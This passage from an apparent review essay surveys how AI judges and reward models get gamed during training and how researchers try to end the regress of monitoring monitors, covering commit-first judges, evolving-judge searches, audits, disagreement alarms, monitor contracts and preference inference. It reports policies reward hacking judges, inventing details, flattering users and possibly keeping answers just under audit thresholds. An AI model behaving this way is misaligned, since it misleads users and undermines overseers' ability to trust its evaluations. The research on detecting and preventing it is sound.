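Other judges also accepted many of the new errors. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after, and a Qwen judge 3.5 times the size of the policy went from 57% to 77%. A strict ensemble, which accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all did, accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three. Combining judges helps little when their errors are correlated. When Zhou trained a policy against the ensemble, the share of the policy's wrong answers that the ensemble accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

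### A judge that answers first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer didn't help much. The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. This is the commit-first method that Gozel tested on programs. In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the proposed answer, which counts as accepted if it matches the judge's own. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

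A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong. Here that limit was 7%, but the judge told to recompute accepted 72% of wrong answers, so it must have been following the answers it was shown.

The stricter version also worked as a reward. Over three training runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed about the same.

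As in Gozel's tests, this works only if the judge can solve the task. In a coding experiment, judges picked the best of 16 programs. Committing to a solution first widened the gap between acceptance and test results from 59 to 64 points for a small judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, but narrowed it from 38 to 23 for a larger one. The mathematics experiment was easier for the judge because the same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy with its reasoning suppressed. A judge supervising a more capable system would instead be the weaker solver. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, which essays and advice don't have.

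### Replacing the judge on a schedule

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of the same name that connects its judges to outside evidence. The name combines the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement, with the Red Queen hypothesis, the hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

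The system searches over versions of a shared codebase. Each version contains agents that do a task, such as writing papers, judges that grade the results, and a meta-agent that edits the code. The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. The system freezes one judge, which grades every task agent throughout the epoch.
2. The meta-agent keeps editing both agents and judges. The system scores the new judges, or challengers, on a fixed anchor of human decisions or test results.
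3. At the end of the epoch, the judge with the best anchor score takes over. If there is a tie, the current judge stays.
4. If the judge has changed, the system erases every record that depended on the old one and recomputes the agents' rankings. It keeps test results and other independent records, and re-grades old agents only when the search returns to them.

Freezing the judge means all scores within an epoch measure the same thing, and erasing old records avoids mixing scores from two judges. In a trial without erasure, outdated scores accumulated until the system stopped replacing judges. In another trial, the system never replaced its paper reviewer, which ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers.

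The anchor score is a deliberately cautious estimate of a judge's true success rate. It is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for that rate, so a judge scores lower if the system has tested it only a few times. A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 items scores about 0.64, so it does not replace a judge that is right on 80 of 100, which scores about 0.73.

### What the guarantee covers

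Let $Q(e)$ be judge $e$'s exact score on the whole anchor and $b(e)$ the system's estimate of it. Suppose every estimate is within $\eta$ of the exact score. If $w$ is the judge with the highest estimate and $e^*$ the one with the highest exact score, then

$$Q(w) \ge b(w) - \eta \ge b(e^*) - \eta \ge Q(e^*) - 2\eta$$

The first step allows for the winner's estimate being too high. The middle step holds because the winner has the highest estimate, and the last step allows for the best judge's estimate being too low. If estimates are within 3 points of the true scores and the best judge scores 80%, the new judge scores at least 74%. The current judge is also a candidate, so replacing it can lower the anchor score by at most 6 points.

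In practice $\eta$ can be large. A challenger needs only five results on the anchor to compete. If all five are correct, its cautious score is 0.61, which is 0.39 too low if the judge is perfect. This makes the system more likely to fail to promote a good challenger than to promote a lucky one.

The guarantee also covers only the anchor score. If each judge's value for the real target differs from its anchor score by at most $g$, the same argument shows that the new judge is within $2\eta + 2g$ of the best available judge on that target. More testing on the anchor reduces $\eta$ but not $g$. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that judges can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor ties them to its standard.

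The other omission is repeated selection on the same anchor, which can favour judges that fit its quirks, as with any reused validation set. Under the guarantee, this still counts as improvement, because $Q$ is the score on those particular items. The system limits the problem by hiding the results used for selection from the meta-agent. On 100 papers that the search hadn't used, the system's best reviewer agreed with the human decisions 84% of the time, compared with 88% for a reviewer from a baseline search with frozen judges.

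A higher anchor score may not mean a more useful judge. In the system's main coding experiment, the first three replacements raised the code reviewer's anchor score from 0.03 to 0.22, yet every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the failing programs it saw during the search. The last reviewer, with an anchor score of 0.48, accepted only 21% of the failing programs it saw, but also only 35% of the passing ones.

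### Results from tests and results from judges

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with the baseline search. The figures are for the best agent that each search found:

| Task | Evolving judges | Baseline | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 82.1% | 75.0% | Software tests |
| Polyglot, shorter programming tasks | 71.7% | 69.9% | Software tests |
| Writing scientific papers | 40.5% accepted | 21.8% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
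| Writing olympiad proofs | 4.33 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 | Three AI graders |

The coding results don't depend on a judge's preferences, but the differences are small enough that chance could easily explain either one. DeepSWE had 28 held-out tasks, so the scores of 82.1% and 75.0% correspond to 23 and 21 tasks. On Polyglot, the difference is three tasks out of 166.

Better judging probably doesn't explain the DeepSWE lead either, because the system found its best coder while the reviewers were still accepting almost everything. But 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and reviewer shared, so work on the reviewer may also have improved the coder.

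The difference in paper acceptance is too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. The four reviewers accepted 5%, 31%, 40% and 86% of the same writer's papers, so they applied different standards. One reviewer came from the same search as the writer, but without it the writer would still lead on average, 44% to 26%. All four reviewers were AI models and no human expert read the papers, so the writer may have learned either to write better papers or to write papers that AI reviewers like.

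Iacob and colleagues tried to make their reviewer stricter. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Each time their system replaced the reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and gave new reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI papers, but its agreement with human decisions fell from 84% to 80%. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody checked whether they were.

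### Training a judge without an anchor

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train a judge on comparisons made inside the loop. A Challenger model writes difficult tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers. The Judge then learns from two kinds of pairs:

- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
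- An answer built from the Solver's solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than its direct answer, because the subtasks should be easier.

The Judge's scores don't affect these labels, so the Judge can't simply confirm its own opinions, as a self-rewarding model can. But the labels are correct only if the assumptions behind them are. Chu and colleagues tested the labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. It agreed with the first kind of label 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both models. It agreed with the second kind 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, so most of these early labels were probably wrong. Agreement with the second kind later rose to 70–80%.

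Over ten rounds, training still raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. Two earlier methods peaked after two rounds. With a frozen Judge, the model made similar progress for three rounds and then levelled off, ending 1.7 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. The difference on checkable tasks is the stronger evidence that training the Judge helped, because a preference for longer answers could have raised the open-ended scores. The Judge may also have learned such a preference, since an answer assembled from several parts is likely to be longer.

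The loop used no new human data, but the Judge was one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, whose developers had curated the training data with human help. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmarks to decide when to stop training, which slightly favours every method they compared.

### Collecting new labels after each round

A developer can also update the reward signal with new labels from people. In iterated training, people compare answers from the latest chatbot, and the developer trains a new reward model on their choices and then trains the chatbot against it. The new labels cover the kinds of answers that the last round of optimization produced, where the old reward model was least reliable.

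*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds, using a gold reward model in place of human judges. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, strong optimization drove the gold model's score below zero. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even under strong optimization, although some overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

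Training each reward model on the labels from every round and restarting the policy from its original version worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from earlier overoptimization. In one variant, the average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

Results with people may be worse than these, because the gold model applied the same standard in every round, whereas a chatbot can influence its users' tastes. New labels also can't correct a mistake that the labellers keep making.

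### Auditing during training

A developer can audit some answers during training instead of waiting for the end of a round. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. It uses *rent*, the economic term for income gained without creating value, to mean the part of a proxy score that true quality doesn't justify. Without audits, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was rent. Policies trained against one reward model invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about things that didn't exist. Policies trained against another left most simple factual questions unanswered.

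In the audit experiments, most answers received the usual proxy score. An audited answer received its gold score instead, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set amount. In the random audits, the chance of an audit times the size of the fine was always 1. Two AI judges then compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting model:

| Audits | Answers audited | Size of fine | Win rate |
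|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |

Rare, severe audits barely improved the answers, although they halved the share of the proxy gain that was rent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few enormous fines dominated the training updates. Frequent audits worked better but required about 61,000 checks in a full training run instead of 6,100. The extra information from these checks may explain part of the benefit. When the researchers audited 5% of answers without fining any, the win rate rose only to 68.0%, which suggests that the fines mattered too.

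Targeted audits checked an answer when the main reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. Each targeted audit was about as effective as a random one. Targeted audits were meant to cover 5% of answers, but the two reward models disagreed more as training went on, which raised the share to 8.2%. The policy may also have learned to keep its answers just below the threshold for an audit, though the evidence for this was weak. Random audits have no such threshold, and their number is predictable.

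The auditors were reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with human auditors, who are slower and less consistent. Wang and colleagues used separate judges for the final comparison because the gold score was part of the training reward. For the same reason, a developer who audits with human labels would need new labels to evaluate the result.

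## Stopping the regress without a further judge

Adding a judge to audit the auditors raises the question of who audits that judge. Researchers in several fields have therefore tried to end the regress without adding another judge. Their proposals include drawing logical conclusions from disagreement, using selection methods with nothing left to tune, offering payments that make careful work worthwhile, and having the judges settle on a weighting among themselves.

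### What disagreement can prove

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) argues in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that "infinite monitoring chains" are inevitable when nobody knows the right answers or wants to take the judges on trust. As a remedy, the paper proposes an alarm that uses only the judges' disagreements.

Suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers as right or wrong, and they disagree on 30. Exactly one judge is mistaken in each of those 30 cases, so they make at least 30 mistakes between them. At least one judge must therefore have made 15 or more, which means they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. If the team requires 90% accuracy, it can tell without checking any answers that at least one judge falls short, but not which one.

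Let $D$ be the number of disagreements among $Q$ gradings, and $W$ the number of cases where both judges are wrong. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = 1 - \frac{D}{2Q} - \frac{W}{Q}$$

The team can count $D$ but not $W$. With 30 disagreements, $W$ could be anything from 0 to 70, so the judges' average accuracy could be anything from 15% to 85%. If the judges agree on all 100 answers, their average accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. The alarm doesn't go off when the judges make the same mistake, and language models often do. A team that kept replacing judges until the alarm stopped would be selecting for agreement, including agreement on wrong answers.

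The same arithmetic applies to people. If two annotators agree on 70% of comparisons, which is typical, they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. A longer paper, Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), suggests that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should always report this limit alongside the agreement rate.

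With three possible verdicts, the alarm takes more work. Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges say which of two chatbot answers is better or call a tie. The two judges were GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors, voting as a group:

| Judge | "A is better" | "B is better" | "Tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

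For each of the 351 possible totals for the answer key, a program checks whether both judges could have reached the required accuracy on every type of verdict. The alarm sounds if none of the totals allows this. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that it would sound for any requirement above 46%, but this seems to be a mistake. If the right verdicts were 6 for A, 15 for B and 4 ties, both judges could have been right on at least two-thirds of each type. The alarm would therefore sound only for requirements above 67%.

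The corrected figure makes the alarm less sensitive. Measured against the majority view of human experts, the benchmark's creators were right on only 25% of the cases where A was better, and GPT-4 was right on only 14% of the ties. An alarm set at 50% would have missed both failures.

The logic depends on every item having a right answer, which is doubtful for ratings on a scale. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), four AI judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and their agreement was only 0.235 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). But the judges used the scale differently, so one that gave a 3 where another gave a 4 may only have been stricter. The paper put the ratings on a common scale by using ratings of answers already known to be correct or wrong, which is evidence from outside the panel.

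Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but they can still leave the judges' accuracy unsettled. Suppose two judges are equally accurate, make independent errors and agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. If their accuracy is $p$, then $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$, so $p$ is either 80% or 20%. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) notes that even in this ideal case someone must still decide between the two solutions. Checking a few of the judges' answers would usually be enough to do so.

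### Evaluation methods that need tuning themselves

The regress also appears in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a system learns a policy from recorded data without trying out actions. A hospital might use it to learn a treatment policy from past records. If several training runs produce different policies, the hospital has to estimate how well each would work, using records of what doctors did under another policy. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*.

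One way is to find the records in which the doctors did what the new policy would have done, and give those records extra weight. This is unbiased but wastes most of the data. If each of 20 steps offers two equally common choices, only about one record in a million matches a given policy at every step. The main alternative is to train a neural network to predict future rewards under the new policy. This needs less data, but someone has to choose the network's size, learning rate and other settings.

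Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that if off-policy evaluation methods are used to tune training settings, "who tunes their hyperparameters?" The usual approach, measuring each method's error on held-out data, doesn't work because estimating that error is another off-policy evaluation problem, as Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020) point out in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*.

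Su and colleagues avoid estimating the error. They order the evaluation methods from least to most biased, which is usually also from noisiest to most precise, and give each estimate a margin for noise. Suppose four methods estimate a policy's value as 10 ± 6, 9 ± 3, 8.5 ± 1.5 and 5 ± 1. The first three ranges overlap between 7 and 10, but the fourth lies entirely below 7, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference. The procedure therefore picks the third method. They proved that its error is within a constant factor of the best available error bound, provided the methods really are in order of bias. The designer bases that ordering on knowledge of the methods, not on the data.

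### Testing predictions against one another

Other selectors test whether a method's predictions are consistent over time. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the predicted total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Correct predictions satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a) = E[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s')\,]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $Q(s')$ is the prediction for the next situation under the policy being evaluated. In words, today's prediction should equal the average of what comes next.

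Checking this is harder than it looks. Suppose a coin flip leads from the start of a game to room B, which pays 1, or room C, which pays 0, and there is no discount. Two methods make these predictions:

| Predictions | Start | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Hedged | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The obvious check adds up the squared gaps between each prediction and what came next. The correct predictions are off by 0.5 at the start and exact afterwards, for a total of 0.25. The hedged ones are off by 0.25 at both steps, for a total of 0.125. The wrong predictions score better because the check counts the coin's randomness as an error.

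*Batch Value-Function Tournament*, or BVFT, removes this randomness by averaging. It compares two candidates at a time and puts situations in the same group if each candidate makes the same prediction for all of them. Within each group, it averages what came next before comparing it with the prediction. In the game, the average after the start is 0.5, so the correct predictions have no error, while the hedged ones are still wrong in both rooms. Each candidate's final score is its worst result against any rival.

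BVFT originally had its own setting for how close two predictions must be to count as the same. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed it by trying several values and keeping the one with the smallest error score. The score rises if the groups are too small, because of random noise, or too large, because different situations are lumped together. On five Atari games, the automatic choice did about as well as the best fixed value chosen in hindsight. BVFT also matched the neural-network method with about a twentieth of the data.

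BVFT failed on simulated robots, where no selector without settings consistently beat a random ranking. The policies were often good, but their value predictions were poor, so BVFT had no good candidates to choose from. Zhang and Jiang then ran the neural-network method with several different settings and let BVFT choose among the results. This did at least as well as the best single setting. However, the slightly stronger of their two versions had a new setting, which they tuned on one robot and reused on the others.

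Liu and colleagues' newer selector, LSTD-Tournament, doesn't need groups. It gives candidate $Q_i$ the score

$$\max_k \Big| E\big[\,Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q_i(s')\big)\,\big] \Big|$$

where $Q_k$ runs through all the candidates, and a lower score is better. Because nothing is squared, the coin's randomness cancels out, and the correct predictions score zero. A plain average of the errors would also give the hedged predictions zero, since they are 0.25 too low in room B and 0.25 too high in room C. Multiplying by the correct candidate's predictions, 1 and 0, leaves only the error in room B, which exposes the mistake. To halve its error, LSTD-Tournament needs about four times as much data, while the theory for BVFT requires 16 times as much.

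Liu and colleagues tested the selectors on a simulated hopping robot. They made 15 versions of its environment with different gravity and 15 with different amounts of noise, treated one version as the real environment, and recorded 3,200 steps in it. LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout, while methods that sometimes beat it failed badly in other environments. It also generally beat selectors that could use the candidate simulators directly, which surprised the researchers.

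The theory behind both tournaments assumes that one candidate is correct, or at least close. When Liu and colleagues removed the true world from the candidates and left only worlds increasingly different from it, every selector's error grew in a similar way. For BVFT, Zhang and Jiang's guarantee allows the best candidate's error to grow by a factor of at least $6/(1-\gamma)$, which is 600 with a typical discount of 0.99. This is a worst case, but it shows how much the result can depend on the list of candidates. The recorded data must also cover the situations the new policy would lead to.

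These selectors stop the regress of settings, but they take the recorded rewards as given. If a chatbot company recorded thumbs-up ratings as rewards, a perfect selector would identify the policy that will earn the most thumbs-up, but it would not detect that some of those ratings reward flattery.

### Planting violations to test the monitor

Economists have approached the problem through incentives. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) designed a contract for a monitor whose work takes effort and whose observations nobody else can see. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title introduces the problem with a restaurant, where Ann hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also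 no reason to check.

Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. Bob gets paid only if he reports a mismatch when she took money and no mismatch when she didn't, so he can be sure of his pay only by checking.

Suppose checking costs Bob effort worth $1, and Ann takes money on 10% of nights. With the payments from Rahman's formal example, Bob earns $1.11 for correctly reporting no mismatch and $10 for correctly reporting one:

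| What Bob does | Average pay | Cost of effort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Always reports no mismatch | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Always reports a mismatch | $1 | $0 | $1 |

At these rates, Bob gains nothing by guessing. If Ann doubles the payments, checking nets him $3 and guessing only $2.

Rahman also shows why this doesn't require a monitor for the monitor. If Bob could depart from his instructions in a way that changes the pattern of reports, Ann can make that departure unprofitable. If a departure never changes the pattern, whatever the other workers do, Bob's reports still reveal their misconduct just as well, so Ann can let him work that way. The same argument applies to any departure from the new way of working, and the sequence of departures ends if Bob has finitely many options. An early version, *But who will monitor the monitor?* (2009),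 concluded that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor".

Someone must still know the truth in the planted cases, keep it secret and pay as promised. Rahman acknowledges that the contract is open to collusion, because a worker told to misbehave could tip off the monitor. The payments also grow as planted violations become rarer. If Ann took money on only 1% of nights, a correct report of a mismatch would have to earn $100.

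*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models monitoring without these protections. Guardians with no ethical motives watch one another in a chain, and any two neighbours can strike a corrupt deal to avoid a punishment. In this model, monitoring is impossible if rewards and punishments are limited in size.

An AI judge would need a modified contract. If a cashier really stole money on a night when Ann took none, Bob would lose his pay for honestly reporting it. This hardly matters in Rahman's model, because the threat of detection keeps the other workers obedient. But an AI that judges chatbot answers will see many real errors, so its developers should mix in answers whose quality they already know and reward it only on those. Rahman notes that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, does this by including images of known quality among those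 that workers check.

The judge must also be unable to tell the planted answers from the others, or training will teach it to be careful only with the planted ones. Developers can plant only errors they know how to make, so the contract can motivate a judge to look for invented citations, for example, but not for a subtle flaw in an argument that the developers would miss themselves.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

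Peer prediction dispenses with planted cases and pays each participant according to what the others say. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), the participants are language models answering the same question. Each round works as follows:

1. One model, the source, gives an answer.
2. An expert model, which may be weaker than the participants, estimates the probability of the answer given by another participant, the target. It does this with and without seeing the source's answer.
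3. The source earns the increase in the log-probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual answer.

If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 50% at first and 80% after reading the source's answer, the source earns $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. If the probability falls to 20%, it loses 0.92. The expert needs to know how one model's answer bears on another's, but not what the right answer is.

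The method assumes that honest, informative answers are the best predictors of what others will say. This is plausible when the participants have learned about the same world in different ways, because the truth is then the main thing their answers share. But if the target believes a popular misconception and the expert's probabilities are the same as before, a source that repeats the misconception earns 0.47, while one that corrects it loses 0.92. Models trained on shared data may have many such misconceptions in common.

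Developers can't tell from the payments alone whether the models are reporting what they believe or the opposite. If all the models answered yes-or-no questions with the opposite of what they believed, and the expert had learned to expect this, their answers would predict one another just as well and earn the same payments. Similarly, two judges agree 68% of the time whether each is right 80% or 20% of the time. Developers can guard against this by checking some of the answers, or by starting with models they have reason to think are mostly honest.

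### Letting the judges settle on a weighting

The last proposal is to accept that the regress is infinite and check whether it converges. In *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, Trammell (2021) considers a person who is unsure how to make decisions under uncertainty. The person might be unsure which of two theories to follow, then unsure how to weigh them against each other, and so on without end.

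Suppose an act will turn out to be worth 0 or 1, with equal probability. One theory values it at its average. A more cautious theory values it halfway between its average and its worst case. The person gives each theory a probability of one half, and applies both of them again to the resulting disagreement:

| Level | Average theory | Cautious theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
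| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The person never finds out which theory is right, but the act still gets a definite value of one third. Trammell proved that this happens for any finite set of theories under certain conditions. Every theory must give an answer in every case, and small changes in its inputs must change its answer only slightly. The same theory must be correct at every level. Most importantly, when the possible values at some level differ, the act's value must lie strictly between the highest and the lowest, which makes the range shrink at every level.

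Two AI judges can settle a dispute about their own reliability in a similar way. Suppose judge A thinks that the team should give A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, while judge B recommends 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The team needs weights to combine these recommendations. If it starts with $w$ as the weight on A, the combined recommendation is

$$w' = 0.8\,w + 0.4\,(1-w)$$

If the judges start with equal weights, the weight on A rises to 0.6, then 0.64, then 0.656, and approaches 2/3, leaving 1/3 for B. It approaches the same limit if the team starts by trusting only A or only B, because each round removes 60% of the remaining distance. The team therefore doesn't have to decide which judge to trust first.

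But the calculation uses only the weights the judges assign to themselves and each other. If A were right 60% of the time and B 90%, A would still get twice as much weight as B, because A gives itself more weight than B gives itself, and B gives A more weight than A gives B. In Trammell's problem, the person lacks a definite value, so convergence solves it. The chatbot team wants to know which judge is accurate, and convergence doesn't show that any more than a coin toss would, though both give a definite answer.

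Convergence also favors the more stubborn judge. If A gives itself all the weight and B still gives A 0.4, the weight on A climbs to 1. Trammell calls uncompromising theories "infectious". Suppose someone gives 99% probability to a theory that values an act by its average outcome and 1% to a theory that counts only the worst case, and considers an act that will be worth 1 with 99% probability and 0 otherwise. Even the average theory's value for the act falls by 1% at each level, so after 917 levels the act ranks below a certain gain of 0.0001. If both judges give themselves all the weight, the weights stay at the team's starting values.

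A team could make the weights informative by having each judge base its recommendation on how both judges had done on a set of checked answers. The judges might then settle on giving B more weight because B had made fewer mistakes, but that information would come from the checked answers.

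## Whether the regress has to end in human judgement

Checked answers can show which of two judges deserves more weight, but someone or something had to check them. The argument that a person must stand at the end of every such chain starts from three premises:

1. A criterion earns trust only by agreeing with something the team already trusts.
2. Whatever it agrees with must have earned trust in the same way.
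3. A chain of such checks can only run on forever, return to an earlier link or stop.

The chain of criteria has to stop somewhere, because nobody can complete an endless chain and circular reasoning could justify any set of criteria. Human judgement looks like the only place it can stop.

The ancient Greek sceptics used the same three possibilities to argue that nobody can justify any belief. They counted stopping as a failure too, because the chain of reasons then ends in an unsupported assumption. Their argument therefore applies to human judgement as much as to an AI judge.

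The philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1973), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, compared the problem of choosing a criterion to sorting apples. You need a test to separate good apples from bad ones, but to know that the test works, you need to see whether it picks out the good ones. "Particularists" start from cases they feel sure of and look for a test that fits them, while "methodists" start from a test and accept what it picks out. Chisholm was a particularist, and admitted that this begs the question.

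The chatbot team is particularist when it trusts its 500 labels and keeps the reward model that matches them best. It would be methodist if it decided that an answer with an invented source is always worse, and threw out every label that contradicted this rule. Most teams probably do some of both.

The first premise is the weakest, because people trust their eyesight before anyone has tested it, and later correct it with instruments that they read by eye. If a source can start with some trust and then gain or lose it, the chain needs a starting point, which could be human judgement, but it doesn't need a final link.

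### Target, instrument and authority

"The regress ends in human judgement" can mean that human judgement defines the target, that it is the best instrument for measuring the target, or that people have the authority to decide. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a patient with a bad knee wants to climb stairs without pain. Her wishes define what counts as success. A scan may be better than she is at predicting which treatment will work, so her judgement may not be the best instrument. She still has the authority to refuse surgery, even if refusing is a mistake.

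The claim about the target depends on which judgement it refers to. If a user's approval in the moment defined a good answer, GPT-4o's flattery would have been good by definition whenever users liked it. The claim is more plausible when it refers to what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. But nobody can observe that judgement directly, so the chatbot team's labels are only estimates of it and may be poor ones.

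### What behaviour and simplicity leave open

A designer can't avoid relying on human judgement by having a system infer what people want from their behaviour, unless the designer adds a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The system observes only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

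In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the better hand. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

Watching Alice in other games would help a human observer, who already makes assumptions about how people behave. It wouldn't help a system without such assumptions, even if it could predict everything she would ever do. At least three accounts fit any behaviour at all:

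| Account | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what they do | Always takes the best action |
| Perfectly perverse | To avoid doing what they do | Always takes the worst action |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Behaves the same whatever the reward |

Preferring the simplest account can favour an absurd one over a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. All three accounts in the table are close to the simplest possible, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any account must imply. A realistic account also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. If that takes 100 extra bits, and each bit halves an account's prior probability, the realistic account starts out about $10^{30}$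 times less likely than an absurd one.

Simplicity also does little to separate a realistic account from its mirror image. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

so a person who wants the opposite and pursues it backwards behaves in exactly the same way. Reversing both signs takes only a short extra instruction.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd and reversed accounts, assuming a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and support this with qualitative arguments, such as the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. Even without the conjecture, simplicity gives no strong reason to choose the realistic account.

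A system therefore needs a *normative assumption*, a belief about people's wants or rationality that it can't get from observation alone. One candidate is that people usually choose what they want when the choice is simple and they know the facts. This would rule out the perverse and indifferent accounts, and a designer could state it once for millions of choices. So the result shows only that someone has to supply an assumption, not that someone has to judge each case.

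Asking people what they want doesn't get around the result, because what they say is part of their behaviour. A perfectly perverse speaker who preferred coffee would also say "I prefer tea". Training on human writing has the same limitation. The writing contains many judgements about what people want, but a designer still has to decide that the system should treat those judgements as mostly true.

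It also matters whose assumptions the designer uses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between and within cultures. In one experiment, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values. A designer who relies on human judgement to end the regress must therefore choose between different people's judgements, or between one person's judgements at different times.

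### The same problem one level up

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues against treating any level as final. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski (2020) explains that designers can't write down what people value, so they have the system learn it. The rule for learning values may also be wrong, so they have the system learn that rule too, and so on. Each step gains something, but Demski (2021) writes in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that problems such as manipulation, and results like Armstrong and Mindermann's, suggest that "we have the same problem one level up".

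Demski's main example is language. No grammar book is complete, published text contains errors, and fluent speakers make mistakes, yet children learn to speak correctly. They learn from many sources without treating any as perfect.

Demski wants AI systems to learn in the same way at every level of feedback. A user might tell a chatbot that an answer was too long, which is feedback about the answer. The user might add that ratings given just before lunch are too harsh, which is feedback about how to read feedback. At the next level, a comment that people often misjudge the causes of their moods would help the chatbot learn how to read feedback. People can give only a few comments at the higher levels, so what the system learns at one level should carry over to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at every level.

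*Learning Normativity* also proposes a design. It uses *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a mostly safe set of options instead of always taking the top one. This limits the damage if the scoring rule is wrong. Other quantilizers choose the scoring rule, the safe set and the fraction, and still others choose theirs, until another layer would change nothing. Demski rated the design against its own requirements:

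| Requirement | Demski's rating |
|---|---|
| No reliance on a perfect scoring rule | Very significantly addressed |
| Learning at every level | Very significantly addressed |
| Sharing lessons between levels | Significantly addressed |
| Accepting feedback on the whole reasoning process | Somewhat addressed |
| Revising the meaning of earlier feedback | "A big failing" |

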